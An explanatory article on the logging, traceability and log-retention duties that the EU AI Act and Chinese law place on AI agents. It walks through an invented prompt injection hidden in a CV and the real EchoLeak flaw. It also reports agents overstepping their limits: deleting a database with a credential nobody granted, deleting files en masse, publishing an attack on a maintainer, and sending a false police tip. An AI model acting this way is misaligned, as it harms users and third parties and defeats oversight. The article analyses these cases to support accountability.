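# Logging, traceability and post-deployment monitoring duties for AI agents

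## How agents act and what records they leave

Logging, traceability and post-deployment monitoring duties require the companies behind AI systems to record what those systems do, keep the records, watch the systems after release and report serious harm. These duties matter most for AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that plan and take actions through software tools with limited human direction. An agent can send an email, change a database or place an order without a person approving each step, and often faster than a person could follow. When such an action causes harm, there may be no witness, and investigators have to rely on the records left by the agent and the systems around it.

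The basic record is the log, an automatic, time-stamped list of events in a system. A trace links the log entries from one task and shows which step led to which. A system is traceable if people can use its records to follow its actions back to their inputs, the software versions that ran and the people involved.

### From instruction to action

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To make an agent, developers add software that turns some of that text into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. The report calls the software that runs this loop the harness. The scaffold is the additional software that gives the model its tools, memory and other services.

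Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to pick five candidates from a folder of CVs. The task runs roughly like this:

1. The recruiter types the instruction. The harness adds the system prompt, a standing text that describes the agent's role and limits, and sends both to the model.
2. The model returns its output. Part of it may be a reasoning trace, in which the model works through the next step in words. Another part may be a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool.
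3. The harness passes that request to another program, such as a file store or a mail server. This is the tool call, and it is the point at which text starts to have effects outside the agent. A cautious designer can make the harness wait here for a person's approval.
4. The tool returns a result, which might be the contents of a CV, an error message or a confirmation that an email has gone out. The harness adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat until the task ends.
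5. Along the way the agent may write notes to its memory, a file or database that it reads again in later tasks. The cause of an action can therefore lie in a session from weeks before.
6. For a large job the agent may start sub-agents, each with its own context, and hand each of them a share of the CVs. The main agent normally receives only what they send back.

Each of these steps can leave a log entry, but some may go unrecorded, depending on how the developers built the software. In joint guidance on agents from 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand warn that tools may act outside the boundary an operator monitors, and that operators cannot always see the sub-agents and secondary tasks an agent starts. Even complete logs are hard to read because they are long, repetitive and loosely structured. An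 investigator cannot rely on running the task again, because model output varies at random and the context changes, so the same prompt can lead to different actions.

Errors can spread between agents through shared files, so a log of the agents' messages alone may not explain what went wrong. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment from mid-2025 in which four agents were organising an event together. OpenAI's model o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Another agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, was told to look the list up and created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that then came across the file treated it as evidence that the list was real, and the four searched for the list for four days while people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

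### Who holds the records

One company rarely does everything involved in building and running an agent. The model developer trains the model. The agent provider develops the agent, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, which makes it a provider under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The deployer uses the agent under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The user gives the agent instructions and is often one of the deployer's employees. A tool operator runs a service that the agent calls, such as email or a hosted database. The affected person is whoever suffers the harm, and may never have dealt with any of the others.

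The table shows a simplified case in which the provider hosts the agent and a different party fills each role. In practice, one company may fill several roles.

| Party | Normally holds | Normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and version records; for a limited time, the text that went into and came out of the model | What happened inside the tools; which person gave the instruction |
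| Agent provider | System prompt, harness code, change history, traces of the tasks it hosts | How the developer trained the model; the deployer's other systems |
| Deployer | Accounts, permissions and settings; logs of its own mail and databases; any audit log the provider supplies | The harness code; often the reasoning traces and the sub-agents' steps |
| User | The instruction and the final answer | Most of the tool calls in between |
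| Tool operator | The request, its time, the credential that came with it, the response | The instruction behind the request; often, whether a person or an agent sent it |
| Affected person | The harm itself and any message received | The logs; often, that an agent was involved at all |

An investigation needs material from several of these rows. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort this material into activity logs (the inputs and outputs of the model and of each component around it), system documentation (versions, change histories, settings) and information about the tools, including their state before and after the agent used them. Even good activity logs leave things out. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose log consists of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data-collection policy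 in an earlier session.

The records also expire at different times. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could sign agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. On the deployer's side, Microsoft automatically logs what users and administrators do with its Copilot assistant when an organisation has auditing switched on. It charges for equivalent audit logs of other companies' AI applications and keeps them for 180 days.

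The record of an agent's action can be split between the recipient and the developer, as a 2026 case shows. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police had the tip, but Anthropic had the information that one of its own tests had produced it. The company did not notify the police until 7 October, more than eleven weeks later, according to CBS News in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

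### What happened, and who answers for it

Reconstruction of a harmful action means working out from records what an agent did, in what order, and what caused each step. Attribution means linking the action to a particular agent, then to a person or organisation, and finally to whoever is legally responsible. People often treat the two as one. Reid and colleagues, for instance, use "causal attribution" for finding which agent or step produced an outcome, which is largely reconstruction, and "principal attribution" for finding who authorised the agent. The distinction matters because either can succeed while the other fails.

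In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the code, and the agent published an attack on him of about 1,100 words. Shambaugh then collected the account's public activity from the code-hosting site GitHub. He wrote in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a long break and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. The activity gave him a good timeline but did not show whose agent it was. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, as The Decoder reported in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

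According to the operator's statement, which The Shamblog published, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies. No single company therefore saw all of the agent's activity, so none could easily have filled the gap in the records. Shambaugh had no logs beyond those on GitHub. He put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the piece without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. His reconstruction was therefore strong on the order of events but weaker on their cause, and he could attribute them only to a pseudonym.

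On 4 July 2025 a researcher at the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft's Copilot would sometimes open a file and return its contents without the access appearing in the audit log. He described the flaw in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), by Office 365 IT Pros, explains that the log still had an entry for the conversation, but the entry lacked the file's name. An employer could therefore have known which employee had used which assistant, and when, but not what the assistant had read. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

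Knowing who started a task is not enough to identify who or what caused the harm. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a 2026 paper on incident reporting for agents, lists other possible causes: the data that a delegated agent received, a malicious delegate or tool, faulty communication between agents, or a mistake in deploying them.

### A leak and a deletion

The various duties can be tested against one invented case. A staffing firm in the EU uses a recruiting agent bought from a provider, which built it on another company's model. A recruiter at the firm asks the agent to screen the applicants for a vacancy, and the agent starts a sub-agent to read the CVs. One CV contains instructions to send the other applicants' details to an outside address, written in white text on a white background so that a human reader cannot see them. The sub-agent passes these instructions back with its summaries, and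 the main agent sends the data using an email tool operated by a separate company. Nobody notices, and nine months later an applicant receives a fraudulent message containing details that appeared only in their application and complains to the firm.

A prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in material that a model will read, so that the model follows them as though they came from its user. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, found that such attacks still succeeded about half the time when the attacker had ten tries. The figure comes from developers' own tests of models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and the success rate had been falling slightly.

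The invented leak resembles EchoLeak, a real flaw that security researchers found in Copilot in 2025. A single email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories still do not explain why the agent complied. To find out, investigators would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the reasoning traces, and the change history of Microsoft's defences.

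In the staffing firm's case, much of that material may be gone, because nine months is about 270 days, well past both the 30-day and 180-day periods above. The applicant database may still hold the CV and the email service may still have a delivery record, but neither would show how the CV led to the email.

In a contrasting case, a software company lets a general coding agent work on its code. The agent runs into an error in a test system, finds a credential with wide permissions in a file on a developer's machine, and uses it to delete the company's main database. No attacker or hidden text is involved, and the staff know within minutes that something has gone wrong. The legal position also differs, because the EU AI Act lists recruitment, but not general coding, among the high-risk uses to which its logging duties apply.

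This second case closely follows a real one. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported an outage of more than 30 hours. Railway hosted the database, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives its account as the tool operator. The deletion request carried a valid token, and Railway's system carried it out as it would a request from an ordinary script. Railway could identify the command and the account, but the reason for the command was in the agent's context, on the customer's side. Railway later recovered the data and now delays every such deletion by 48 hours.

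PocketOS's founder asked the agent to explain the deletion, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. That explanation is weaker evidence than the logged command, because the model generated it after the event, in the same way as any other output, and it may not match what led to the deletion. Similar reports have continued. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* described a developer's allegation that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

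### Kinds of instrument

Documents that require or recommend such records differ considerably in force. Binding law, such as the EU AI Act, creates duties that authorities or courts can enforce. A policy document states what a government intends or expects, and usually needs a law or a regulator's decision before it binds a company. A technical standard specifies how to do something, and binds those who adopt it or must follow it under a law or contract. Reid and colleagues cite AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that requires logging the full chain of execution. Voluntary guidance recommends good practice, with no penalty for ignoring it. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to keep unified audit logs of exchanges between agents and to deny agents write access to logs. A research proposal, such as the list of records that Ezell and colleagues want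 companies to retain, has no force until somebody adopts it, though it may be far more specific about agents than the law.

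## What the EU AI Act requires a system to record

Three articles of the EU AI Act determine whether an agent must produce a log and what the log must make possible. Article 6 defines high-risk systems, Article 12 requires them to be able to record events, and Article 13 requires the provider to explain the records to the deployer. Companies do not have to comply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, because an amendment of July 2026 postponed the requirements.

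### Article 12, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of Article 12, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime, so notes that staff write afterwards do not count. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, the lifetime runs from deployment to decommissioning, so a provider cannot drop the logging in a later release. Read literally, the paragraph concerns what the system is able to record. Articles 19 and 26 contain separate duties to keep the records.

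Paragraph 2 requires a level of traceability that suits the system's intended purpose. To reach it, the system must be able to record events relevant to three aims:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification (a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original compliance assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose);
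- helping the provider with post-market monitoring under Article 72;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation under Article 26(5).

An email from the staffing firm's recruiting agent to an unknown outside address would be relevant to risk. If the firm connected a new tool that let the agent reject applicants by itself, that could be a substantial modification. A rise in failed tool calls across many customers would matter for the provider's monitoring, while an unusual shortlist would matter for the firm's own monitoring.

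Article 12(3) applies only to remote biometric identification systems, which identify people by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. These systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 sets no fixed list of fields for other systems.

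### Purposes instead of fields

Every other provider has to work out which events serve the three aims. Compliance material often makes the law look more definite than that. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an AI tool for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, treats a log as deficient if it lacks any of six "mandatory" fields: system ID, timestamp, input reference, output, operator ID and risk flags. These are sensible things to record, but Article 12 does not list them. A recruiting system might comply without logging an operator ID, and might fail to comply despite logging all six fields if its log left out what the agent did with its tools.

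The same uncertainty affects companies that try to comply early. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) follows a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source program for tracing the inputs, outputs and costs of language-model applications. The developers could then trace errors that customers reported, but the paper rates compliance with Article 12 as only partial because the logs identified the customer organisation and not the individual user. The paper bases this finding on paragraph 3, so the gap is a legal defect only for remote biometric systems. Even so, anyone investigating the staffing firm's leak with such logs would learn which firm had started the task but not which recruiter. Logging individual users would close the gap, but the paper notes that it may conflict with data privacy.

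Article 12 does not require tamper-proof logs, as Help Net Security's article acknowledges, although people often claim that the Act does. Nor does Article 12 expressly require providers to make tampering detectable. An unsigned log can still be good evidence if it agrees with a separate record, such as a mail server's. The article's author, who is building a product that signs agents' log entries cryptographically, therefore goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. Providers may have other reasons to protect their logs, including the Act's cybersecurity requirements in Article 15.

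Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. The instructions would need to show the staffing firm where the agent's records are, how to export them and what each type of entry means. Article 13 does not by itself entitle the firm to every log entry the provider holds.

### Which agents the duty covers

The Act has no separate legal category for agents. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which promotes open standards for agents, notes that whether an agent is high-risk depends on the job its provider intends it to do, not on its autonomy or the power of its model. Article 12 applies to whoever builds a high-risk system on top of a general-purpose model, while the model's developer has separate obligations under other parts of the Act. The Act can also apply to companies outside Europe if people in the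 EU use their system's output.

A system can become high-risk through a product or through a use. The product route covers goods under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The AI system must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, an outside check before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, narrowed this route. A system that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also moved machinery to a separate regime, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements, including logging, to the machinery rules by August 2028.

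Most office agents would come in through the use route. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. An agent in one of these areas is not automatically high-risk, because the provider must intend it for one of the listed uses. Even then, Article 6(3) exempts it if it meets any one of four conditions:

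- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files before an assessment begins.

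A system that profiles people cannot be exempted under any of these conditions. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. An exempt system has no logging duty under Article 12. Its provider must only document its reasons for claiming the exemption and register the system in an EU database. The provider decides whether the system is exempt, but an authority can later overrule that decision and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

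The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, address agents directly. The draft treats linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider could not split an agent into modules that each perform a small procedural task and claim the exemption for each. One passage can be read as denying the exemption to any component of an agentic system, while another could still allow it for procedural functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into individual decisions. The final wording will matter a good deal to companies that supply single components. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification, although the reviewer's role can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory.

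The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

Article 2 of the Act also excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a system's release. The testing exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The recruiting agent's provider could therefore test it on invented CVs without any duty under Article 12, but a trial on real applicants at the staffing firm would need to follow the Act's separate rules for such tests.

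### The recruiting agent and the coding agent

The recruiting agent is covered because Annex III lists systems for analysing and filtering job applications and for evaluating candidates. One example in the draft guidelines is a tool that ranks applicants and produces a "top 5 candidates" list. Recruiters can override that ranking, but it is still a main input to their decision. The agent also cannot use the exemption, because it evaluates applicants' suitability from their personal data, which is profiling.

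The sub-agent that reads the CVs is harder to classify on its own. The European Commission lists as exempt a system that only organises information from CVs into a searchable database, and one that schedules interviews. But this sub-agent's summaries shape the shortlist, so it is part of the high-risk system and the logging requirement covers its steps. This matters for the leak because the hidden instructions entered through the sub-agent.

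The email tool belongs to another company, and an ordinary mail service is not an AI system. Article 25 still requires the agent's provider to agree in writing with suppliers of models, tools and services on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider could use that agreement to obtain the mail service's delivery records. Suppliers of publicly available free and open-source tools are exempt from this duty.

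Even when the Act's logging requirement applies, the log may lack the entry needed to explain an incident. A provider that considered prompt injection would record which document each summary came from and where each email went. A provider that considered only biased rankings might record scores and shortlists in detail but treat outgoing email as routine. Both could claim to have recorded events relevant to risk, and an authority would have to decide whether the second provider's log was adequate for an agent that could send email.

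Article 12's logging duty does not normally cover the coding agent, because coding is not a listed use and the severity of a harm does not bring a system under the article. Any record of the agent's actions then exists because the provider or deployer chose to keep it, or because a contract or another law required it.

Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent screening CVs. On this reading, a coding agent marketed as a general office assistant could be high-risk even for a customer who uses it only for code. The provider can avoid this by clearly limiting the product's uses in all its materials. If a customer then uses the agent to rank job applicants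 anyway, the customer may itself become the provider and take on the duty to build in logging.

### New dates and the case against the delay

The Act originally applied these rules to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2027. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier date, and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. According to its preamble, the delay was needed because technical standards, official guidance and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were all behind schedule. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without justification.

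That reasoning is open to objection for logging. A company can record its agent's tool calls without waiting for a European standard, as the company in *Engaged AI Governance* did with free software. People harmed in the sixteen months between the old and new dates for Annex III cannot rely on Article 12 to ensure a record exists. But a company that builds its logs now cannot be sure they will match the standard, and authorities that have not yet been set up cannot inspect them.

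The amendment's transitional rule may matter more than the delay. The rules cover systems already on the market when they start to apply only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union extended this exemption to later copies of the same type and model, so a provider that sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without the logging capability. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but systems for a private staffing firm have no such deadline.

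How long an agent keeps this protection depends on what counts as a significant change in design. Providers often replace the underlying model, rewrite the system prompt or add tools, and each of these can change what an agent does. The amendment does not specify whether a new model version counts as a significant change. If it does, few agents will stay outside the rules for long; otherwise, an agent from 2027 could remain in use for years with no duty under Article 12.

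### What the standards add

Technical standards are supposed to turn the three aims into something an engineer can build. A harmonised standard is one written for an EU law and listed in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. No such standard on logging exists yet, but two documents are in preparation.

The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as common capabilities and requirements for logging events, with a supporting information model, for use alongside a risk management system. National bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June.

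The European document, prEN 18229-1, is closer to the Act. An earlier version, which the Institute for Standardization of Serbia still lists, covered logging, transparency and human oversight in one part, but the drafters have since given each subject its own. The logging part went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. That would leave providers about six months before the Annex III rules apply, if there are no further delays. The human oversight part was open for comment until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards body.

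The draft logging part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) groups events by the aims in Article 12. Separate clauses cover events that help to analyse hazards, may indicate a substantial modification, support post-market monitoring or help the deployer. Providers must also keep reassessing which events to log. Other clauses cover storage, retention, privacy and the protection of logs.

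The draft would fill part of the gap, but its table of contents lists no clause on agents or tool calls. According to its introduction, it will set requirements for how to determine which events to log, which suggests that providers will still make much of the choice themselves. Two companies could follow the same method and log different events because they had identified different hazards.

### The entries for one tool call

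Suppose the staffing firm's agent emails the applicants' details to the attacker on 3 March 2028, after the rules have begun to apply. The table gives five invented entries to show what a useful log of that email would contain. A fingerprint in the table is a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if the contents change.

| Entry | Time | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 10:41:52.004 | Task 4471, sub-agent 2: opened CV 187; fingerprint of the file; pointer to the text as the model received it |
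| Hand-over | 10:42:03.611 | Sub-agent 2 returned summary 12 to the main agent; source: CV 187; pointer to the summary |
| Request | 10:42:07.310 | Main agent requested the email tool; recipient's address; fingerprint of the attachment; summary 12 in context; versions of the agent, model and system prompt |
| Permission | 10:42:07.342 | Rule 7, version 3, allowed the call; human approval not required; task started by recruiter account 31 |
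| Result | 10:42:08.120 | Mail service accepted the message; the service's own message number |

The request entry shows that the agent asked to send an email, and the result entry shows that the mail service accepted it. AAIF recommends recording both, along with the model and policy versions active at the time. A request alone doesn't show what the tool did, since the tool might have refused it or done something different.

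The permission entry shows why nothing stopped the email. It resembles a requirement that *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes from a security standard by OWASP, a software security non-profit. For security-critical actions that an agent takes on its own initiative, the log should capture the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the outcome of the decision. No one approved this email, and the entry has to show that explicitly, because a blank field could equally mean that the software had failed to record an approver.

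With the source and hand-over entries, an investigator can trace the email back to summary 12 and then to CV 187, where the stored text would reveal the white-on-white instructions. Without those entries, the log would still prove the leak, but the investigator wouldn't know which of the hundreds of CVs it came from. The full set of entries is strong evidence of the cause but not proof, because it shows only that the summary was in the model's context when the model requested the email.

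Such a log creates its own risks, because the stored texts contain applicants' personal data and a second copy of every CV gives thieves another target. The table therefore records a fingerprint of the attachment instead of the file itself, which still lets an investigator check whether a file found elsewhere is the one the agent sent. A fingerprint would not be enough for the CV, because the investigator needs to read the text the model was given.

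Article 12 names none of the five entries. A provider would struggle to defend a log without the request and the result, since sending personal data to a stranger is plainly relevant to risk. The source and hand-over entries rest on the vaguer standard of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. Some evidence suggests that lawyers would expect them. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of how well language models judge compliance with the Act, legal experts assessed technical documentation article by article. The most frequent weakness under Article 12 was a failure to log the system's intermediate decision steps. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise the experts' comments.

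The permission entry is more disputed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that reconstructing the chain of authorisation becomes a legal obligation for high-risk agents, but concedes that no regulation mandates the specific requirements it proposes. The concession fits Article 12 better, since the article does not mention authorisation. A provider could reasonably log authorisation as relevant to risk, but an authority could not cite a statutory list that requires it.

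### Delegation and human oversight

A log of this kind mainly records what the software does. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that such logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and a high-risk system work together. A log may contain all the inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors and still not show a failure in how people and the system shared the work. For example, a recruiter may have believed that the agent only sorted applications when it was rejecting them, or may have approved a shortlist without looking at it.

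The paper calls this the interaction-trace gap and proposes a minimum record with six elements:

- transfers of authority between people and the system;
- the system's declared role beside the role it played in practice;
- the points at which a person was supposed to exercise oversight;
- repair episodes, in which someone notices a misunderstanding and corrects it;
- grounding signals, a term that in the study of conversation refers to signs that the parties understand each other;
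- who owned the final decision.

The argument has a weakness as a reading of the law. Article 12(3) requires a record of the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. This separate requirement would hardly be needed if the general duty in Article 12(2) already covered human oversight in every high-risk system. The draft European standard likewise has a clause on the people involved in review only in its biometric part. The best defence of the paper's argument is that traceability must suit the system's intended purpose. If a tool is meant to help a person decide, what the person did with its output is arguably part of how the system functions.

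Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, may be a better legal basis. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) concludes that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. *Agentic process evidence* also treats logging and enabling oversight as separate duties. On this view, the missing record might not breach Article 12 but could leave the provider with no evidence that it complied with Article 14.

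The six elements are more useful in some cases than in others. The paper applies them to an invented hiring workflow and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its website chatbot gave a passenger about bereavement fares. The passenger's screenshot of the conversation was enough to establish what the chatbot had told him. A fuller record might have helped the airline find out why the error went uncorrected, but the tribunal did not need one to decide who was responsible.

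In the staffing firm's leak, the comparison of roles would help most. The agent's declared role was to screen CVs, so a record that it had also sent files to an outside address would have stood out, perhaps within days instead of nine months. The record of oversight points would show that nobody had to approve outgoing email. Recording who owned the final decision would help less, because the recruiter decided whom to interview but no person decided to send the data. A form that required a name could make the recruiter look responsible for an action they knew nothing about. None of the six elements is meant to preserve the hidden text in the CV, so the proposed record can only supplement the entries for the tool call.

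The coding agent presents a different difficulty. It gained the power to delete the database when it found a credential in a file. This was the most important transfer of authority in the case, but nobody had granted that authority, and the software accepted the credential as valid. An automatic log would show that the agent read a file and, moments later, ran a command that succeeded. To record a transfer of authority, the harness would need a list of the credentials the company meant the agent to use, and it would have to check every call against that list. The company could have used the same check to block the deletion just as easily.

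## How long logs must be kept, and by whom

A log with all five entries for the leaked email helps an investigator only if someone still has it when the complaint arrives. The EU and China both require companies to keep certain logs for at least six months. The staffing firm's leak takes nine months to surface, so a company that kept its logs for only six months could lawfully delete the evidence three months before anyone looked for it.

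### The six-month floor in the EU

Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs those systems generate automatically, and Article 26(6) places a nearly identical duty on deployers. Both duties apply "to the extent such logs are under their control". Under both articles, the logs must be kept for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19*; European Commission, *Article 26*). For the recruiting agent, both duties start on 2 December 2027, together with the logging requirement in Article 12.

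Compliance checklists can omit everything but the six-month minimum. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*, for example, gives only that figure and places it under Article 12 rather than Article 19. A provider that deletes its logs after six months may still breach Article 19 if the system's purpose requires keeping them longer.

How far beyond six months the logs must be kept is open to argument. The recruiting agent's provider could argue that a vacancy closes within weeks, so six months covers the hiring process and most complaints about it. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has only two months to claim compensation for discrimination. An authority could answer that the agent handles the personal data of hundreds of people, and that data theft is often discovered late, when someone uses the data. The wording slightly favours the provider because it ties the period to the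 system's purpose, not to the ways it can fail. But Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks, and a log deleted before a foreseeable harm could be discovered does little to help.

The Act does not specify when the six months begin. The natural reading is that they run separately for each entry, from when the system creates it.

### Ten years for the documentation

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, quality management system records and EU declaration of conformity for ten years after it places the system on the market or puts it into service. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, distinguishes this period from the six months for keeping logs and from Article 12's requirement to log throughout the system's lifetime. A system used for fifteen years may have to produce logs that whole time, even if its provider deletes each entry after six months.

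The technical documentation covers the system's design, its tests, its human oversight arrangements and the changes the provider made over time. Years after the leak, an investigator could use it to check whether the provider had considered hidden instructions in CVs and which tools it expected the agent to use. That might be enough to show carelessness, but the documentation would not record the email of 3 March 2028. It would also cover many versions of the agent, and only the log records which one was running that morning.

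### Financial firms

Financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules must keep their logs as part of the documentation they already hold under financial services law. Article 19(2) of the AI Act sets this rule for providers, and Article 26(6) sets an equivalent one for deployers. The Act gives no number of years for these logs, so the period for a bank's credit-scoring agent depends on which financial record the log belongs to.

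The EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation requires investment firms to keep data on all their orders and transactions for five years, and firms that use high-frequency trading algorithms must also keep time-sequenced records of the orders they cancel. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers to keep most business communications for three years and their core ledgers for six. China's Securities Law requires securities companies to keep clients' orders and transaction records for at least twenty years.

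Companies can evidently store records of fast, automated activity, such as trades, for years when the law requires it. Agent logs are only partly comparable to trading records, which consist mostly of prices, quantities and times in a fixed format. An agent's log can contain whole letters and CVs, often from people who never chose to deal with the company that stores them.

### Who controls a log on someone else's cloud

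Neither Article 19 nor Article 26 defines "control". The recruiting agent runs on the provider's cloud, where the provider stores the trace and decides when to delete it, so the provider controls the trace on any sensible reading. Whether the staffing firm also controls it depends on what the product allows the firm to do with it.

Article 26(6) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep only the logs under their control. If the provider holds the logs and gives the deployer no access, the deployer has nothing to keep under that rule, and Article 19 still binds the provider. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 12 logging recordkeeping deployer obligations* therefore overstates the duty when it argues that a deployer in this position cannot comply. However, Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the agent in operation, which is hard to do without records. After a complaint, the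 deployer would depend on the provider's goodwill or on its contract to get them.

Many products give customers only partial access to logs. According to Tencent Cloud's *Operation Logs*, customers of its agent development platform can view operation logs for the whole enterprise or for a single workspace. Viewing a log does not let the customer keep it longer. If the customer can export it, there is a good argument that the exported copy is under the customer's control and that the six-month retention period applies to it. The log's contents also matter. Tencent Cloud describes entries showing that a user performed an operation at a certain time, and such an entry could identify the recruiter without showing what the agent did next.

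Neither article covers the email company's delivery record, because the high-risk system did not generate it. They probably don't cover the prompts and outputs that the model's developer stores on its own servers either, and the developer may delete those after 30 days. A careful provider would copy the tool's response and the model's text into its own log at the time of the call, because its suppliers may no longer have their records when an investigation begins.

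Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the staffing firm is normally the controller, because it decides why and how to use the applicants' data, and the provider is its processor and acts on its instructions. A processor must delete or return the data when the contract ends, unless EU or national law requires it to store them. Article 19 of the AI Act requires the provider to store the logs, so if the firm moved to a competing product in June 2028, the provider would still have to keep the log of the March email until September.

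*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists proof of log retention among the evidence that smaller deployers are likely to lack. A contract clause requiring the provider to keep logs for six months does not prove that the provider kept them. The staffing firm could check by asking every few months for the complete trace of one old task.

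### China's duties to keep logs

China's retention duties are spread over laws on networks, online content and personal data, with no single counterpart to Articles 12 and 19. Most of these laws predate the wide use of agents.

The broadest duty is in the Cybersecurity Law, which requires network operators to monitor and record how their networks run and any network security events, and to keep the relevant network logs for at least six months. A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, so the term would cover both the staffing firm and its provider if they were in China. The duty moved from Article 21 to Article 23 on 1 January 2026, when an amendment took effect that added two articles earlier in the law, one of them on AI. The amendment also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, according to Mondaq's *Revisions to Cybersecurity Law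 Completed*, although the law reserves that amount for violations with especially grave consequences.

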